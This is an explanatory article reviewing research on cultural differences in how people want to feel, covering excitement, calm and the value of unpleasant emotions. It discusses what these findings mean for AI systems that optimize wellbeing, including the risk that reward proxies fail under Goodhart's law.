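# Cultural variation in valued emotions and AI systems that optimize wellbeing

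## Feelings, wellbeing and what it means to optimize them

Affect valuation is the study of which feelings people want to have, as distinct from the feelings they do have. People differ in this, partly because of the cultures they grew up in. Some want mainly excitement and others calm, and some mind sadness or fear much more than others do. These differences matter for software that aims to improve how people feel, because it needs a definition of feeling better, and a definition that suits one person can be wrong for another.

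When someone tells a chatbot on the evening after a funeral that they feel low, any reply will steer them toward some feelings over others. The chatbot can suggest something lively, such as ringing a funny friend, or offer a breathing exercise. It can also ask about the person who died, which will probably make the next ten minutes sadder. Makers of sympathy cards face a similar choice. *Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) reports that North American cards contain more positive words and living flowers than German ones, which contain more negative words and shrivelled leaves. Card makers can print different cards for Ohio and Bavaria, but a chatbot's developer usually trains one model for both.

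### A map of feelings

Psychologists often describe feelings by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how activated or calm they are. Both pleasant and unpleasant feelings can be activated or calm. The affective circumplex is a circular map of feelings on which valence runs from left (unpleasant) to right (pleasant) and arousal runs from bottom (calm) to top (activated), with the two lines crossing in the middle.

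Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, divide the map into eight regions. Surprise is at the top and idleness is at the bottom, both with no marked valence. The pleasant side, on the right, runs down from high-arousal states such as excitement and enthusiasm, through plainly pleasant feelings like happiness, to low-arousal states such as calm and peacefulness. The unpleasant side, on the left, runs down from fear and nervousness (high arousal), through sadness (moderate arousal), to dullness (low arousal).

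Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but they differ in arousal. In *Affect Valuation*, Tsai gives the example of people who surf and people who sunbathe, who all want to feel good but go about it differently. A mood score that runs only from bad to good cannot distinguish excitement from calm. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* makes the same point about exercise. Hard interval training might raise both arousal and pleasantness, while gentle stretching might lower arousal and leave pleasantness unchanged. A researcher who asks only whether mood improved will miss the drop in arousal from stretching.

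The map's right angle implies that how pleasant a moment was (its valence) tells you nothing about how activated it was (its arousal), which is only approximately true. In *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe*, Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023) asked 8,590 university students in 33 societies to recall the clearest moment of the previous day and rate how they had felt. Strict independence was not the best description of any of the 33 samples. When the samples were pooled, more pleasant moments tended to be more activated, while unpleasant moments could be activated, flat or anything between. The link was loose and its strength varied, with valence accounting for 5% of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing. Some of the link may come from the questionnaire, since words such as "determined" and "activated" themselves sound pleasant. Even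 so, a designer who took liveliness as a sign of feeling well would be right somewhat more often than chance, but would keep misjudging calm, contented people.

### How people feel and how they want to feel

Actual affect is how a person feels, usually averaged over a typical week. Ideal affect is how that person would like to feel. Most of this research uses a questionnaire called the Affect Valuation Index. In the *English Version of AVI*, people rate the same 39 feelings twice. They first rate how often they actually have each feeling over a typical week, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how often they would ideally like to have it. The score for a group of feelings is the average of its ratings, so someone whose ideal ratings are 5 for enthusiastic, 4 for excited and 3 for elated has an ideal score of 4 for high-arousal positive states.

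The feelings people have and the feelings they want are only partly related. Tsai and colleagues pooled data from 31,034 people, and the correlations between actual and ideal affect ranged from .20 to .48 across regions (a correlation of 1 would mean that either score exactly predicted the other). On average, people wanted more of the pleasant feelings than they had, and less of the unpleasant ones. Calm and related feelings averaged 3.06 for actual and 3.95 for ideal, while sadness and related feelings averaged 2.25 and 1.46. The ideal average for sadness is above 1, the score for "never", so some people reported that they would ideally feel sad, lonely or unhappy at least occasionally, though careless answers could account for part of that.

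Both kinds of affect can also be momentary. Tsai points out in *Dynamics of ideal affect* that someone who generally wants to feel excited may want to feel calm during a difficult exchange with a colleague. A mourner may also want to feel something different from usual. A questionnaire about typical weeks, completed last spring, is therefore a poor guide to what someone wants to feel tonight.

Avoided affect is the feelings a person wants not to have. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* used an extended questionnaire with a third pass, in which people rated how often they wanted to avoid each feeling. The third pass is useful because not wanting a feeling is different from wanting to be rid of it. A mourner may have no wish to be sad and still not want anyone to take the sadness away. They may even think they ought to be sad, which is a separate attitude that Tsai calls "should"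 affect.

### Feeling well and living well

Feelings are only one part of wellbeing. The OECD's guidelines (2025) divide subjective wellbeing into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia. Affect is how someone feels. Life evaluation is a considered judgement, such as how satisfied someone is with their life. Eudaimonia covers a sense of worth, meaning and purpose, and it is broad enough that Abdallah and Mahoney, in an OECD working paper, suggest measuring twelve separate elements of it.

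All of these are still self-reports. Many philosophers use "flourishing" more broadly, to include the state of a person's relationships and character as well as their sense of meaning. You can be wrong about whether your friends are loyal or whether you are honest, but hardly about whether you feel sad.

On the evening after the funeral, these aspects of wellbeing diverge. The mourner's momentary affect is low, but their satisfaction with life may not have changed, and their sense of meaning may be stronger than usual. If the chatbot's reply is so diverting that the mourner doesn't phone a sister who is also grieving, the mourner feels better that evening but the relationship is slightly worse.

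### Objectives, rewards and proxies

A wellbeing objective is the aspect of how a person feels or fares that developers train, score or instruct a system to improve. Much training gives each piece of behaviour a number, called a reward, and adjusts the system to make behaviour with high rewards more likely. Developers cannot wait ten years to learn whether a reply helped a mourner, so they base the reward on a proxy, which is something they can measure now that usually goes along with what they care about. Examples include a thumbs-up and a mood rating that the user enters after the chat.

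A proxy can work well for a while and then fail badly. Suppose an app divides a user's ten free hours a week between lively outings and quiet evenings. The user enjoys both but tires of each, so the benefit from each grows only with the square root of the hours spent on it. The app's reward counts only the hours of outings.

- One hour out and nine in: the reward is 1, and the user's benefit is √1 + √9 = 4.
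- Five and five: the reward is 5, and the benefit is √5 + √5, about 4.5.
- Ten out and none in: the reward is 10, and the benefit is √10, about 3.2.

Anyone who checked at the halfway point would conclude that the reward was a good one. Past that point, the reward keeps rising while the user does worse and worse, ending up below where they began. The reward gives no weight to quiet evenings, and each one takes up an hour that could earn reward, so a strong optimizer removes them all, though a weak one would have left most of them alone. Leaving quiet evenings out of the reward does harm only because they compete for the same hours as the activities it counts. This general pattern is often called Goodhart's law. Because of it, a gap in a questionnaire that might only blur a survey can do real harm once the questionnaire becomes a training signal.

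### Two assumptions about good feeling

A system that aims at wellbeing can make at least two mistaken assumptions about feelings. The arousal assumption is that high-arousal pleasant feelings are the best ones to produce. The discomfort assumption is that unpleasant feelings are always a loss and that the system should reduce them as much and as soon as it can.

People tend to picture feeling as a single line, which makes it easy to confuse the assumption that discomfort should be removed with the assumption that good feelings are high in arousal. Yik and colleagues describe two such lines. One runs from sadness to excitement, so moving away from sadness means moving closer to excitement. The other runs from tension to calm, so relief from discomfort means calm. On the full map, a system can be built on either assumption without the other. A meditation app that tries to dissolve every unpleasant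 feeling into calm makes only the discomfort assumption. A coaching app for climbers might accept that its users will be cold, bored and frightened but still treat exhilaration as the only pleasure worth having, which is the arousal assumption without the discomfort one.

Misreading the label "positive affect" can bias a measure of wellbeing toward high-arousal feelings. In one widely used model of affect, the term refers to a dimension that runs from sluggish to excited, while calm sits at the low end of a separate dimension, "negative affect". *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024) reviewed 140 research articles and found that more than half of those using this model misread the terms, taking "positive affect" to cover all pleasant feelings. An engineer who used the positive affect scale as a general measure of feeling good would reward enthusiasm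 but not peacefulness.

Even a simple objective can build in the assumption that discomfort is always bad. If a system maximizes pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones, it treats an hour of sadness after a funeral as just as bad as one on any other evening. Panic and depression are bad for the people who have them, and most of those people want relief. But it is open to dispute whether discomfort is always bad and whether it should be relieved quickly.

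### Comparing groups of people

Claims about cultural differences in what people want to feel are claims about group averages. Researchers usually measure the gap with the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If one group averages 3.6 on wanting excitement and another 3.4, and the spread within each is 0.5, then d = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. With bell-shaped scores, a random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the second about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The gaps that Tsai and colleagues report between cultural groups in wanting excitement or calm are all smaller than this example, so a person's group is weak evidence of what that person wants to feel.

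Averages can also mislead because of response style, the habits people bring to rating scales. Some groups tend to choose the middle of a scale, while others are more willing to choose the ends. Suppose Ana rates her ideal excitement, calm and sadness 5, 3 and 1, and Ben rates his 4, 3 and 2. Ana may want excitement more than Ben does, or Ben may just avoid extreme answers. The OECD accepts that people use scales differently but holds that the data are still meaningful.

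One remedy is to ipsatize the scores, which means expressing each answer relative to the person's own average. Tsai and colleagues subtract the person's average over all items, then divide by the spread (the standard deviation) of that person's answers. Ana and Ben both average 3, but her spread is 2 and his is 1, so both sets of scores become 1, 0 and −1. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* only subtracts the average. That corrects for people who rate everything high, but not for people who favor the ends of the scale. Ana's scores would become 2, 0 and −2, while Ben's would become 1, 0 and −1.

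Ipsatized scores are relative, so they cannot show that someone wants more of every feeling. Each score also depends on the person's other ratings. If Ana had rated sadness 4 instead of 1, her average would have been 4, and her excitement rating would have been one point above it instead of two, although she wanted excitement exactly as much as before. A group that is more accepting of unpleasant feelings can therefore appear less keen on pleasant ones.

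Measurement equivalence is the requirement that a questionnaire work the same way in each group. In its weaker form, the same change in feeling must change ratings by the same amount in each group. If wanting calm one unit more adds 0.8 to the rating of "peaceful" in one language, it should add 0.8 in the other. The stronger form also requires that people who want calm equally give the same rating. If they rate "peaceful" 4 in one language but rate its translation 3.5 because that word sounds a little lazy, the half-point gap does not reflect a difference in how much calm they want.

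Comparing group averages properly requires the stronger form. Tsai and colleagues tested both forms for actual and ideal affect in all eight regions. The weaker form held in fifteen of the sixteen tests, with one narrow miss, and the stronger form held in only five. They attributed this to response styles, and found a similar pattern of results with raw and ipsatized scores. That is only partly reassuring, because ipsatizing corrects for how a person uses the whole scale, but not for a single word whose meaning changes slightly in translation.

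## Which pleasant feelings people in different cultures want

Affect valuation theory is an account of where ideal affect comes from and how it guides what people do. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, began the work with colleagues in the early 2000s, and Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) published the first tests in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*. The theory has three premises:

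- How people want to feel differs from how they actually feel.
- Culture shapes how people want to feel more than how they do feel. Temperament (lasting tendencies such as being outgoing or easily upset) does the reverse.
- People act, knowingly or not, to bring about the feelings they want.

If this is right, two people can feel the same emotions over a week and disagree about whether it was a good week. They will also try to improve a bad week in different ways.

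Most of the evidence comes from the Affect Valuation Index, a questionnaire in which a rating of 2 means "a small amount of the time", 3 "about half the time" and 4 "most of the time". The excitement score usually covers "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated", and the calm score "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed". Researchers have translated the questionnaire into at least twelve languages, and some have dropped "euphoric" because too many participants did not know the word.

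### Influencing others and adjusting to them

Tsai and colleagues traced cultural differences in ideal affect to how much people aim to influence others or adjust to them. On their account, American culture encourages people to influence others by asserting their own needs and getting others to change, while many East Asian cultures put more weight on adjusting to others by holding back one's own needs and changing one's own behavior. Influencing people takes action, such as speaking up or starting things, which raises arousal. Adjusting involves waiting and watching, which goes with lower arousal and wider attention to one's surroundings. People then come to value the feelings that suit their goals.

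In one of the 2006 paper's two studies, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than East Asian Americans did. In the other, European Americans differed from Hong Kong Chinese in the same way. Chinese Americans in that study wanted excitement as much as European Americans did, and wanted calm more than either other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement or calm they actually felt.

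People whose feelings fell short of their ideals also reported more symptoms of depression. This link was strongest for excitement among European Americans and for calm among Hong Kong Chinese, while both feelings mattered among Chinese Americans.

Tsai, Miao and colleagues tested the proposed cause in *Influence and Adjustment Goals* (2007). They first surveyed 225 European American, 198 Asian American and 145 Hong Kong Chinese students, who rated how important they found goals such as having an impact on others or going along with what others want. European Americans cared much more about influence than the Hong Kong students (d = 1.08) and less about adjustment (d = 0.66). The differences in ideal affect were in the predicted direction but considerably smaller (d = 0.27 for excitement and 0.39 for calm).

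The researchers then checked how much of those differences the goals could explain. European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese differed in how much they wanted excitement, and controlling for influence goals cut that difference by about half. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Adjustment goals explained only about a quarter of the difference in how much the same two groups wanted calm. Nor did adjustment goals explain why Asian Americans wanted calm more than European Americans did, since those two groups cared about adjustment about equally.

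The calm result also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. In the raw ratings, the Hong Kong students wanted calm slightly less than the European Americans did (3.88 against 4.07). But they rated excitement much lower (3.20 against 3.73), so they scored higher on calm once the researchers ipsatized the ratings, adjusting each one for the person's answers overall. Compared with the European Americans, the Hong Kong students therefore wanted calm more relative to other feelings, but not more in the raw ratings.

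A survey cannot show that goals change what people want to feel, so the same paper also reports three experiments. In the first, 90 women from the same three cultural groups worked in pairs, and both women in each pair had the same set of cards showing geometric figures. The leader arranged twelve of her cards and described them, and the matcher tried to reproduce the order. After eight cards, the experimenter interrupted and asked both women how they would ideally like to feel at that moment. Leaders wanted more excitement than matchers (d = 0.45). Matchers wanted more calm than leaders, but that difference (d = 0.35) could be due to chance.

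The second experiment, with 94 women, dropped the titles "leader" and "matcher" because they might themselves suggest how a person ought to feel. It also made the adjusting role more demanding by having each woman first put the cards in an order she liked, so that the one who had to adjust then took her own arrangement apart. This time the results were clear for both excitement (d = 0.45) and calm (d = 0.39). The roles did not reliably change how much excitement or calm the women actually felt in either experiment.

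In the third experiment, 140 men and women expected to build something from blocks with a partner, who did not actually exist. Some expected to direct the partner and others to follow the partner's directions. While waiting, participants chose between two music CDs, one with a surfer on the cover and one with a man meditating above a bay. The odds of choosing the surfer CD were 3.6 times as high among those who expected to direct. They were also 2.7 times as high among European Americans as among Hong Kong Chinese, regardless of role. However, the experimenter had asked for the CD that would help most with the task, so the choice partly reflects what people thought would help them do it.

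The roles had much the same effect in all three cultural groups. Students in Hong Kong who had to lead wanted more excitement, and Americans who had to follow wanted more calm. Cultural differences in ideal affect may therefore come partly from how often people lead or follow. But the card experiments had only about fifteen pairs per group, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate cultural difference in how people responded.

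### Two decades of answers in one file

For a meta-analysis published in December 2025, Tsai and colleagues collected individual participants' answers rather than combining published averages, as most meta-analyses do. This let them score the same words in every study. Their 124 datasets covered 31,034 people and the years 2002 to 2023. They searched 12,533 records, requested data for the 103 suitable reports they found, and also asked for unpublished work. Of the 88 reports they used, 18 were unpublished. Many of the original teams had used the questionnaire for purposes other than comparing cultures, so they had little reason to withhold an unwelcome result about culture.

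The main comparison included 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians, who were Chinese (including Hong Kong Chinese), Taiwanese, Japanese or South Korean. Tsai and colleagues compared ipsatized scores and held actual affect constant, so that a group would not appear to want calm more just because its members felt calm more often. When they compared actual affect, they held ideal affect constant. They also accounted for similarities among people in the same study.

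The table gives the differences between European Americans and East Asians.

| Feelings | How people wanted to feel | How people actually felt |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | European Americans higher, d = 0.32 | No clear difference, d = 0.08 |
| Calm | European Americans higher, d = 0.15 | East Asians higher, d = 0.08 |
| Hostility, nervousness, fear | East Asians higher, d = 0.22 | No clear difference, d = 0.04 |
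| Dullness, sleepiness, sluggishness | East Asians higher, d = 0.51 | East Asians higher, d = 0.18 |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant feelings | European Americans higher, d = 0.48 | European Americans higher, d = 0.13 |

In every row, the groups differ more in what they want to feel than in what they do feel, as the theory predicts. The excitement result also matches the prediction, though it is modest. A randomly chosen European American would want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 times in 100.

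European Americans valued calm more than East Asians did, which contradicts the theory. The widest gaps were for unpleasant feelings, which the original account of influence and adjustment was not mainly about. East Asians were less intent on maximizing pleasant feelings and minimizing unpleasant ones. The d of 0.51 refers to the words "dull", "sleepy" and "sluggish", not to words for grief or distress.

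*Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* gives simple averages for single words, not adjusted for actual affect, which show that some of these gaps come mostly from one word. Most of the difference in ideal excitement comes from "excited", and much less from "enthusiastic" or "elated". The difference in ideal calm comes almost entirely from "calm", since the two groups gave nearly identical ipsatized ratings to "peaceful" and "relaxed". They also gave "sad" the same ipsatized rating (−0.84), although East Asians minded "lonely" less. So the table doesn't show that East Asians in general want to be sad more than Americans do.

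### What every group wanted

Across the whole sample, people wanted calm more than excitement (3.95 against 3.54), and the same was true in each of the three main groups. These raw ratings don't fit a popular summary of this research, which is that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm.

| Average ideal rating, 1 to 5 | European Americans | East Asian Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
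| Happiness, contentment, satisfaction | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.07 |
| Calm | 4.04 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Excitement | 3.65 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| Dullness, sleepiness, sluggishness | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| Hostility, nervousness, fear | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Loneliness, sadness, unhappiness | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

The average European American wants to be calm most of the time, and excited between half and most of the time. A system built on the arousal assumption would therefore misjudge the average European American as well as the average East Asian.

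Cultures differ in how strongly people want to avoid unpleasant feelings, but all three groups wanted far more pleasant than unpleasant feeling. The groups differ by at most about 0.4 points in any row, while within each group, every pleasant row is at least 1.6 points higher than every unpleasant one. Even the East Asian average for dullness is below 2 ("a small amount of the time").

Calm's lead over excitement depends on which words are used to measure them. European Americans rated "enthusiastic" (3.96) as highly as "calm" (3.94), and East Asians also rated the two almost equally. "Elated" lowers the excitement score, perhaps because few people would want to be elated for most of an ordinary week. The scale also measures roughly how much of the time people want to have a feeling, which is different from how much they value it. Someone could want to be calm on most days but still value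 most the excitement of playing in a band two evenings a month.

### Why the calm result reversed

In 2006 European Americans valued calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did, but in the pooled data they valued it more than East Asians did. Tsai and colleagues think European Americans changed. European American samples' ratings of ideal calm rose slightly, by 0.009 points a year, or about 0.18 points over two decades. The other two groups showed no clear trend for calm, and none of the three showed one for excitement, dullness or fear.

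The researchers suggest several causes, including the attacks of September 11, financial crises, gun violence, political polarization, social media and the spread of meditation. European Americans also reported feeling less calm and less excited over the years, and more fearful or hostile. People may want calm more when they have less of it. The meta-analysis could not test any of these explanations.

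The trend is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.02 to about a third of a point over twenty years. A direct test of whether the three groups had different trends narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .053). The data also come from different people in different studies, not the same people followed over time. In the 2007 survey, European Americans' raw ratings of calm were already 0.19 points above those of Hong Kong students, about the same as the raw gap with East Asians in the pooled data (0.20). Part of the reversal may therefore come from scoring or from who took part, rather than from a change in what people want to feel.

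The results also differ by research team. In studies by Tsai's team, European Americans and East Asians did not differ in ideal calm, while in other teams' studies European Americans wanted calm more. This might be because Tsai's team usually sets stricter rules about where participants and their parents grew up. The pattern from 2006 did not reappear in either set of studies. Tsai had already noted in 2017 that each group's average ratings for ideal excitement and calm varied from study to study.

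Even if Americans say they want calm more than they used to, they may not act on it. Tsai and colleagues describe two studies using games in which players decided how much money to entrust to a partner. East Asian players invested more in partners who looked calm than in those who looked excited or neutral. European American players gave equally to calm and excited partners, although they had reported wanting calm more than excitement. The researchers point out that excited faces are still common in American media, including children's storybooks and leaders' official photographs.

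### Differences inside the groups

East Asian groups differ considerably in how much they want to feel excitement. South Koreans had the highest ipsatized score for ideal excitement (0.64), followed by Taiwanese (0.59), Chinese (0.53) and Japanese (0.28). The gap between South Koreans and Japanese (d = 0.85) was more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. Tsai and colleagues had predicted that South Koreans would score high, partly because South Korea has many Christians and a large American military presence, but they did not test either cause. A study that compares Americans only with Japanese people would find a much bigger cultural difference than one that compares them only with South Koreans.

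Japanese and Taiwanese participants scored higher on ideal calm than Chinese participants. South Koreans had the lowest average, but the estimate was so imprecise that their true average could be anywhere from well below the other groups' to above them all.

East Asian Americans fell between European Americans and East Asians in how much they wanted excitement, and were close to European Americans on most other feelings. In student samples they mostly resembled European Americans, but in community samples they sometimes resembled East Asians. This variation is not surprising, because the label "East Asian American" covers both the children of recent immigrants and people whose families arrived five generations ago.

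Older people in all three groups wanted excitement less, by 0.006 points for each year of age. A fifty-year age difference corresponds to 0.3 points, roughly the same as the raw gap between European Americans and East Asians. Older people also minded dullness less. Among East Asians and East Asian Americans, but not European Americans, older people wanted calm less too. None of these studies followed people as they aged, so the differences could reflect generations rather than aging.

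Women in all three groups wanted calm more than men did, and wanted less hostility, nervousness and fear. Gender differences in wanting excitement varied by group. European American men and women did not differ, East Asian women wanted it more than men, and East Asian American women wanted it less.

People who placed themselves higher on a five-step scale of social class wanted to feel slightly less calm and slightly more of the unpleasant feelings, both high-arousal and low-arousal. Ideal calm differed by only about 0.15 points between the lowest step and the highest.

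These comparisons also tested the influence and adjustment account. Earlier research had suggested that women and people of lower social class are more oriented toward adjusting to others, so Tsai and colleagues correctly predicted that both would want calm more. The same reasoning implied that people of higher class would want more excitement, but they did not. Men and people of higher class were also predicted to want dullness less, but they wanted it more. Even the correct predictions can have other explanations. For example, people with less money may want calm because they are tired and under strain.

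### How far the evidence reaches

In the meta-analysis, the differences between European Americans and East Asians in excitement and in unpleasant feelings appeared in published and unpublished data, among students and in the wider community, and in studies by Tsai's team and by others. Research of this kind often lacks such consistency. Missing data could still bias the result, since the researchers could not obtain 27 datasets, mostly because the authors did not reply. But the missing results would have to be unusual to overturn a pattern that also held in the unpublished data the researchers did obtain.

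The measurement is less secure because Tsai and colleagues compared groups on ipsatized scores, which failed the weaker test of measurement equivalence for ideal excitement. Requiring the three words to work alike in all groups worsened the statistical model's fit by .028, well over the limit of .01. The raw ratings nearly always passed this test. Consistent with the failure, the groups' averages differ much more for "excited" than for "elated". Some of the difference between groups (d = 0.32) may therefore come from what "excited" means in each language, though the groups also differ in the same direction on raw scores.

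The questionnaire has become more reliable for unpleasant feelings. In 2006, the ratings for wanting to feel hostile, nervous and fearful were only weakly consistent with one another, with reliabilities between .23 and .48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the pooled data, the reliability was .73.

All the ratings in the meta-analysis are self-reports, and people may not know how they want to feel, or may give the answer they think is proper. The trust games showed that people's answers and behavior can differ. The pooled data also cannot show that culture causes any of these differences, and they do not test the half of the premise that concerns temperament. In an early article for the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai reported that personality traits explained more of how people felt than of how they wanted to feel, but few studies have examined this since.

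The meta-analysis's most serious limitation is its narrow coverage. About 56% of participants were in the United States or Canada and 25% in East Asia. About 61% came from university samples, and the average age was 26. All the African data came from 208 people in Ghana, and the Latin American data from about 1,100 people in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. Tsai and colleagues did not compare averages for countries with only a few hundred participants, so the meta-analysis supports no firm conclusions about most of the world.

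There is little evidence on South Asia, for example, which is home to about a quarter of humanity. In *Understanding Cultural Influences on Ideal Emotions in South Asian and Americans*, Dave (2026) set out to extend the theory to the region by studying 145 people in India, 13 South Asians in the United States and 75 Americans. Tsai's team is now collecting data in India, Turkey and Jordan.

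## Cultural differences in the value of unpleasant feelings

People in all the groups that Tsai and colleagues compared wanted to feel pleasant emotions far more than unpleasant ones. But a person may still want to keep an unpleasant feeling because it helps with a task, suits the occasion or brings them closer to someone else. Some people also distrust happiness and think that too much of it makes misfortune more likely.

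### How much people want to avoid feeling bad

Asking people how sad they would ideally like to be reveals little, because nearly everyone answers "hardly ever". In *The negative feelings that people want to avoid* (2013), the psychologist Birgit Koopmann-Holm therefore asked 119 European American and 104 German students how much they wanted to avoid unpleasant feelings, a measure called avoided affect. A statistical model that treated wanting and avoiding these feelings as exact opposites fitted the data much worse than one that kept them separate. The avoidance ratings were also more consistent, with reliabilities of .76 to .92, compared with .43 to .69 for ratings of how much students ideally wanted to have these feelings.

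European Americans wanted to avoid unpleasant feelings more than Germans did. Converted to effect sizes, the gaps are roughly d = 0.5 for fear, hostility and nervousness, 0.45 for sadness and loneliness, and 0.35 for dullness. The two groups felt fear and dullness about equally often, but Germans felt sad slightly more often.

Researchers often describe both of these Western groups as individualistic. Yet they differ more in avoiding fear than European Americans and East Asians differ in wanting excitement (d = 0.32), though the two figures measure different things. A developer who sorted users into East and West would miss the difference between these two groups.

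Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, in *The Cultural Shaping of Compassion*, trace the difference to American "frontier" values, such as achieving one's goals and overcoming nature. People who held these values more strongly were keener to avoid unpleasant feelings. Their explanation also holds that settlers crossed the Atlantic to escape bad circumstances, while those who stayed learned to live with theirs, but this historical claim is harder to test.

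### Worry and anger as tools

Worry can help people prepare, and anger can help them stand their ground. Koopmann-Holm cites research in which people prone to worry were more likely to choose to worry before a hard task. *Wanting to Maximize the Positive and Minimize the Negative* (Sims, Tsai and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people facing a confrontation amplified their anger more, and their happiness less, than people who expected to collaborate.

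According to *Two Sides of Emotion*, Asians are more likely than Euro-Americans to believe that unpleasant emotions help with motivation and thinking, and less likely to try to repair their mood after something bad happens. Sims and colleagues cite a study of students who had received a bad grade. European Americans wanted to improve their mood more than Asian Americans did, and differences in how much the students valued unpleasant feelings explained the gap. Those who stayed disappointed may have had a good reason to, but the study doesn't show that they did better in the next exam.

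A feeling that is useful to one person can also hurt another. In *Valuing High Arousal Negative States Increases Negative Responses Toward Outgroups Across Cultures*, Clobert, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) asked 227 European Americans to imagine that someone from another cultural group made them uncomfortable at school, work or home. The more participants ideally wanted to feel states such as anger and fear, the more acceptable they found harmful responses, and the more likely they said they were to respond in those ways. Samples of 162 people in Canada and 170 in Taiwan showed the same pattern. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that an AI system should not encourage every unpleasant feeling a user values.

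### Feelings that fit the occasion

Koopmann-Holm cites a study in which people came to prefer unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones when a close friend moved abroad. Cheerfulness can seem out of place in that situation, and they may have wanted to feel sad without expecting the sadness to achieve anything.

In *The secret to happiness* (2017), Maya Tamir and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea, that people are happier the more they feel the emotions they want to feel. They attribute this view to Aristotle and compared it with the view that people are happier the more pleasant emotions they feel. They asked 2,324 people in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel, and measured their wellbeing and depressive symptoms. People who more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel were happier, even when those emotions were unpleasant. On this view, someone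 who wants to be angry about an injustice may be better off angry than indifferent.

Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds* points out that the study was correlational and covered only a few kinds of emotion. Happy people may find it easier to accept whatever they feel, in which case happiness would cause the match rather than result from it. The two views agree most of the time, because most people want mostly pleasant emotions. They disagree in cases like the evening after the funeral, when the mourner may not want to be cheered up.

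### Sharing someone's sadness

Sadness can bring people closer when they are willing to share it. In *Focusing on the negative* (2014), Koopmann-Holm and Tsai asked whether the feelings people want to avoid (their "avoided affect") influence how they comfort each other. They compared more than 700 American and German sympathy cards, according to Fradera's *What can bereavement cards tell us about cultural differences* (2014). They also asked people in both countries to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died and to choose a card from each of three pairs. One card in each pair focused on the loss ("take time to grieve") and the other was more hopeful ("let time heal your soul").

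Among Germans, 72% chose at least one mournful card, compared with 37% of European Americans. The more people wanted to avoid unpleasant feelings, the less comfortable they were sending the mournful cards, and this explained part of the difference between the countries.

In another experiment, some participants used a joystick to push unpleasant images away, while others pulled them closer. In both countries, those who pushed the images away were less likely to choose a mournful card. The exercise may have changed more than how much people wanted to avoid feeling bad, but the result suggests that nationality does not fix people's preference for a type of card.

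Koopmann-Holm and Tsai also asked people which cards they would rather receive if they had lost someone themselves. Given two pairs to choose from, 38% of Germans and 16% of European Americans picked at least one mournful card. Random choices would include at least one mournful card 75% of the time with two pairs and 88% of the time with three. Germans therefore probably also preferred the hopeful cards, but less strongly than Americans did. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* seems to overstate the difference by calling German preferences the opposite of American ones.

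These deaths were all imaginary, but *Consoling the Bereaved* describes a study of 105 young adults who had lost someone. They generally found it helpful when people were present, listened and showed concern, and unhelpful when people gave advice or played down their feelings. A mourner can like a hopeful card and still not want people to play down the loss.

People who want to avoid feeling bad may also miss the suffering of others. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai report preliminary results from a study using an image that could look like a suffering face, a laughing face or both. The more people wanted to avoid unpleasant feelings, the more likely they were to see only the laughing face.

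### Distrust of happiness and mixed emotions

In a 2014 review, Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers used "aversion to happiness" to mean the belief that people should be wary of happiness, for example because it makes misfortune more likely. Sims and colleagues suggest that people may also be wary because a very happy person can draw attention, overshadow others and make them jealous, which is a bigger problem where people care a lot about fitting in. The meaning of the word "happiness" may matter too. *Predictors of Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures* cites a comparison of dictionaries from 30 countries, some of which defined happiness more by luck or outward conditions than by inner feeling. People who think of happiness as luck would naturally expect it to run out. None of this shows how common the wariness is, or that the feared misfortunes happen.

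A person who is wary of happiness may dampen a good feeling instead of savoring it. Yuri Miyamoto and Xiaoming Ma studied this in 2011 and attributed cultural differences to a "dialectical" script, according to GoodTherapy's *Are Western Cultures Happier Than Eastern Cultures?* Dialectical thinking here means expecting contradiction, change and balance, so that good and bad naturally come together. Miyamoto suggested that therapists should not assume that Asian clients have a mental health problem just because they don't try to make themselves feel better.

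Ma, Tamir and Miyamoto, in *Socio-cultural instrumental approach to emotion regulation*, argue that cultural differences in savoring and dampening good feelings should be larger when people are pursuing a goal, because that is when beliefs about what those feelings are useful for matter most. On this account, a student might dampen the pleasure of a good mark while revising for the next exam but enjoy a party as much as students from other cultures do.

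Sims and colleagues studied mixed emotions, meaning pleasant and unpleasant feelings that occur together. They gave 354 students handheld computers that signaled six times a day for a week. At each signal, the students rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel at that moment.

| Students | Ideal: pleasant minus unpleasant | Actual: pleasant minus unpleasant | Change in pleasant feeling per one-point rise in unpleasant feeling |
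|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 2.55 | 1.08 | −0.50 |
| Chinese American | 2.32 | 1.10 | −0.46 |
| Beijing Chinese | 1.46 | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 1.35 | 0.88 | −0.01 |

When European Americans' unpleasant feelings rose by one point, their pleasant feelings typically fell by half a point. Among Hong Kong students, the two were practically unrelated. In all four groups, people who more strongly wanted to maximize pleasant feelings and minimize unpleasant ones had fewer mixed emotions. Yet the groups did not differ reliably in the overall balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings they actually had.

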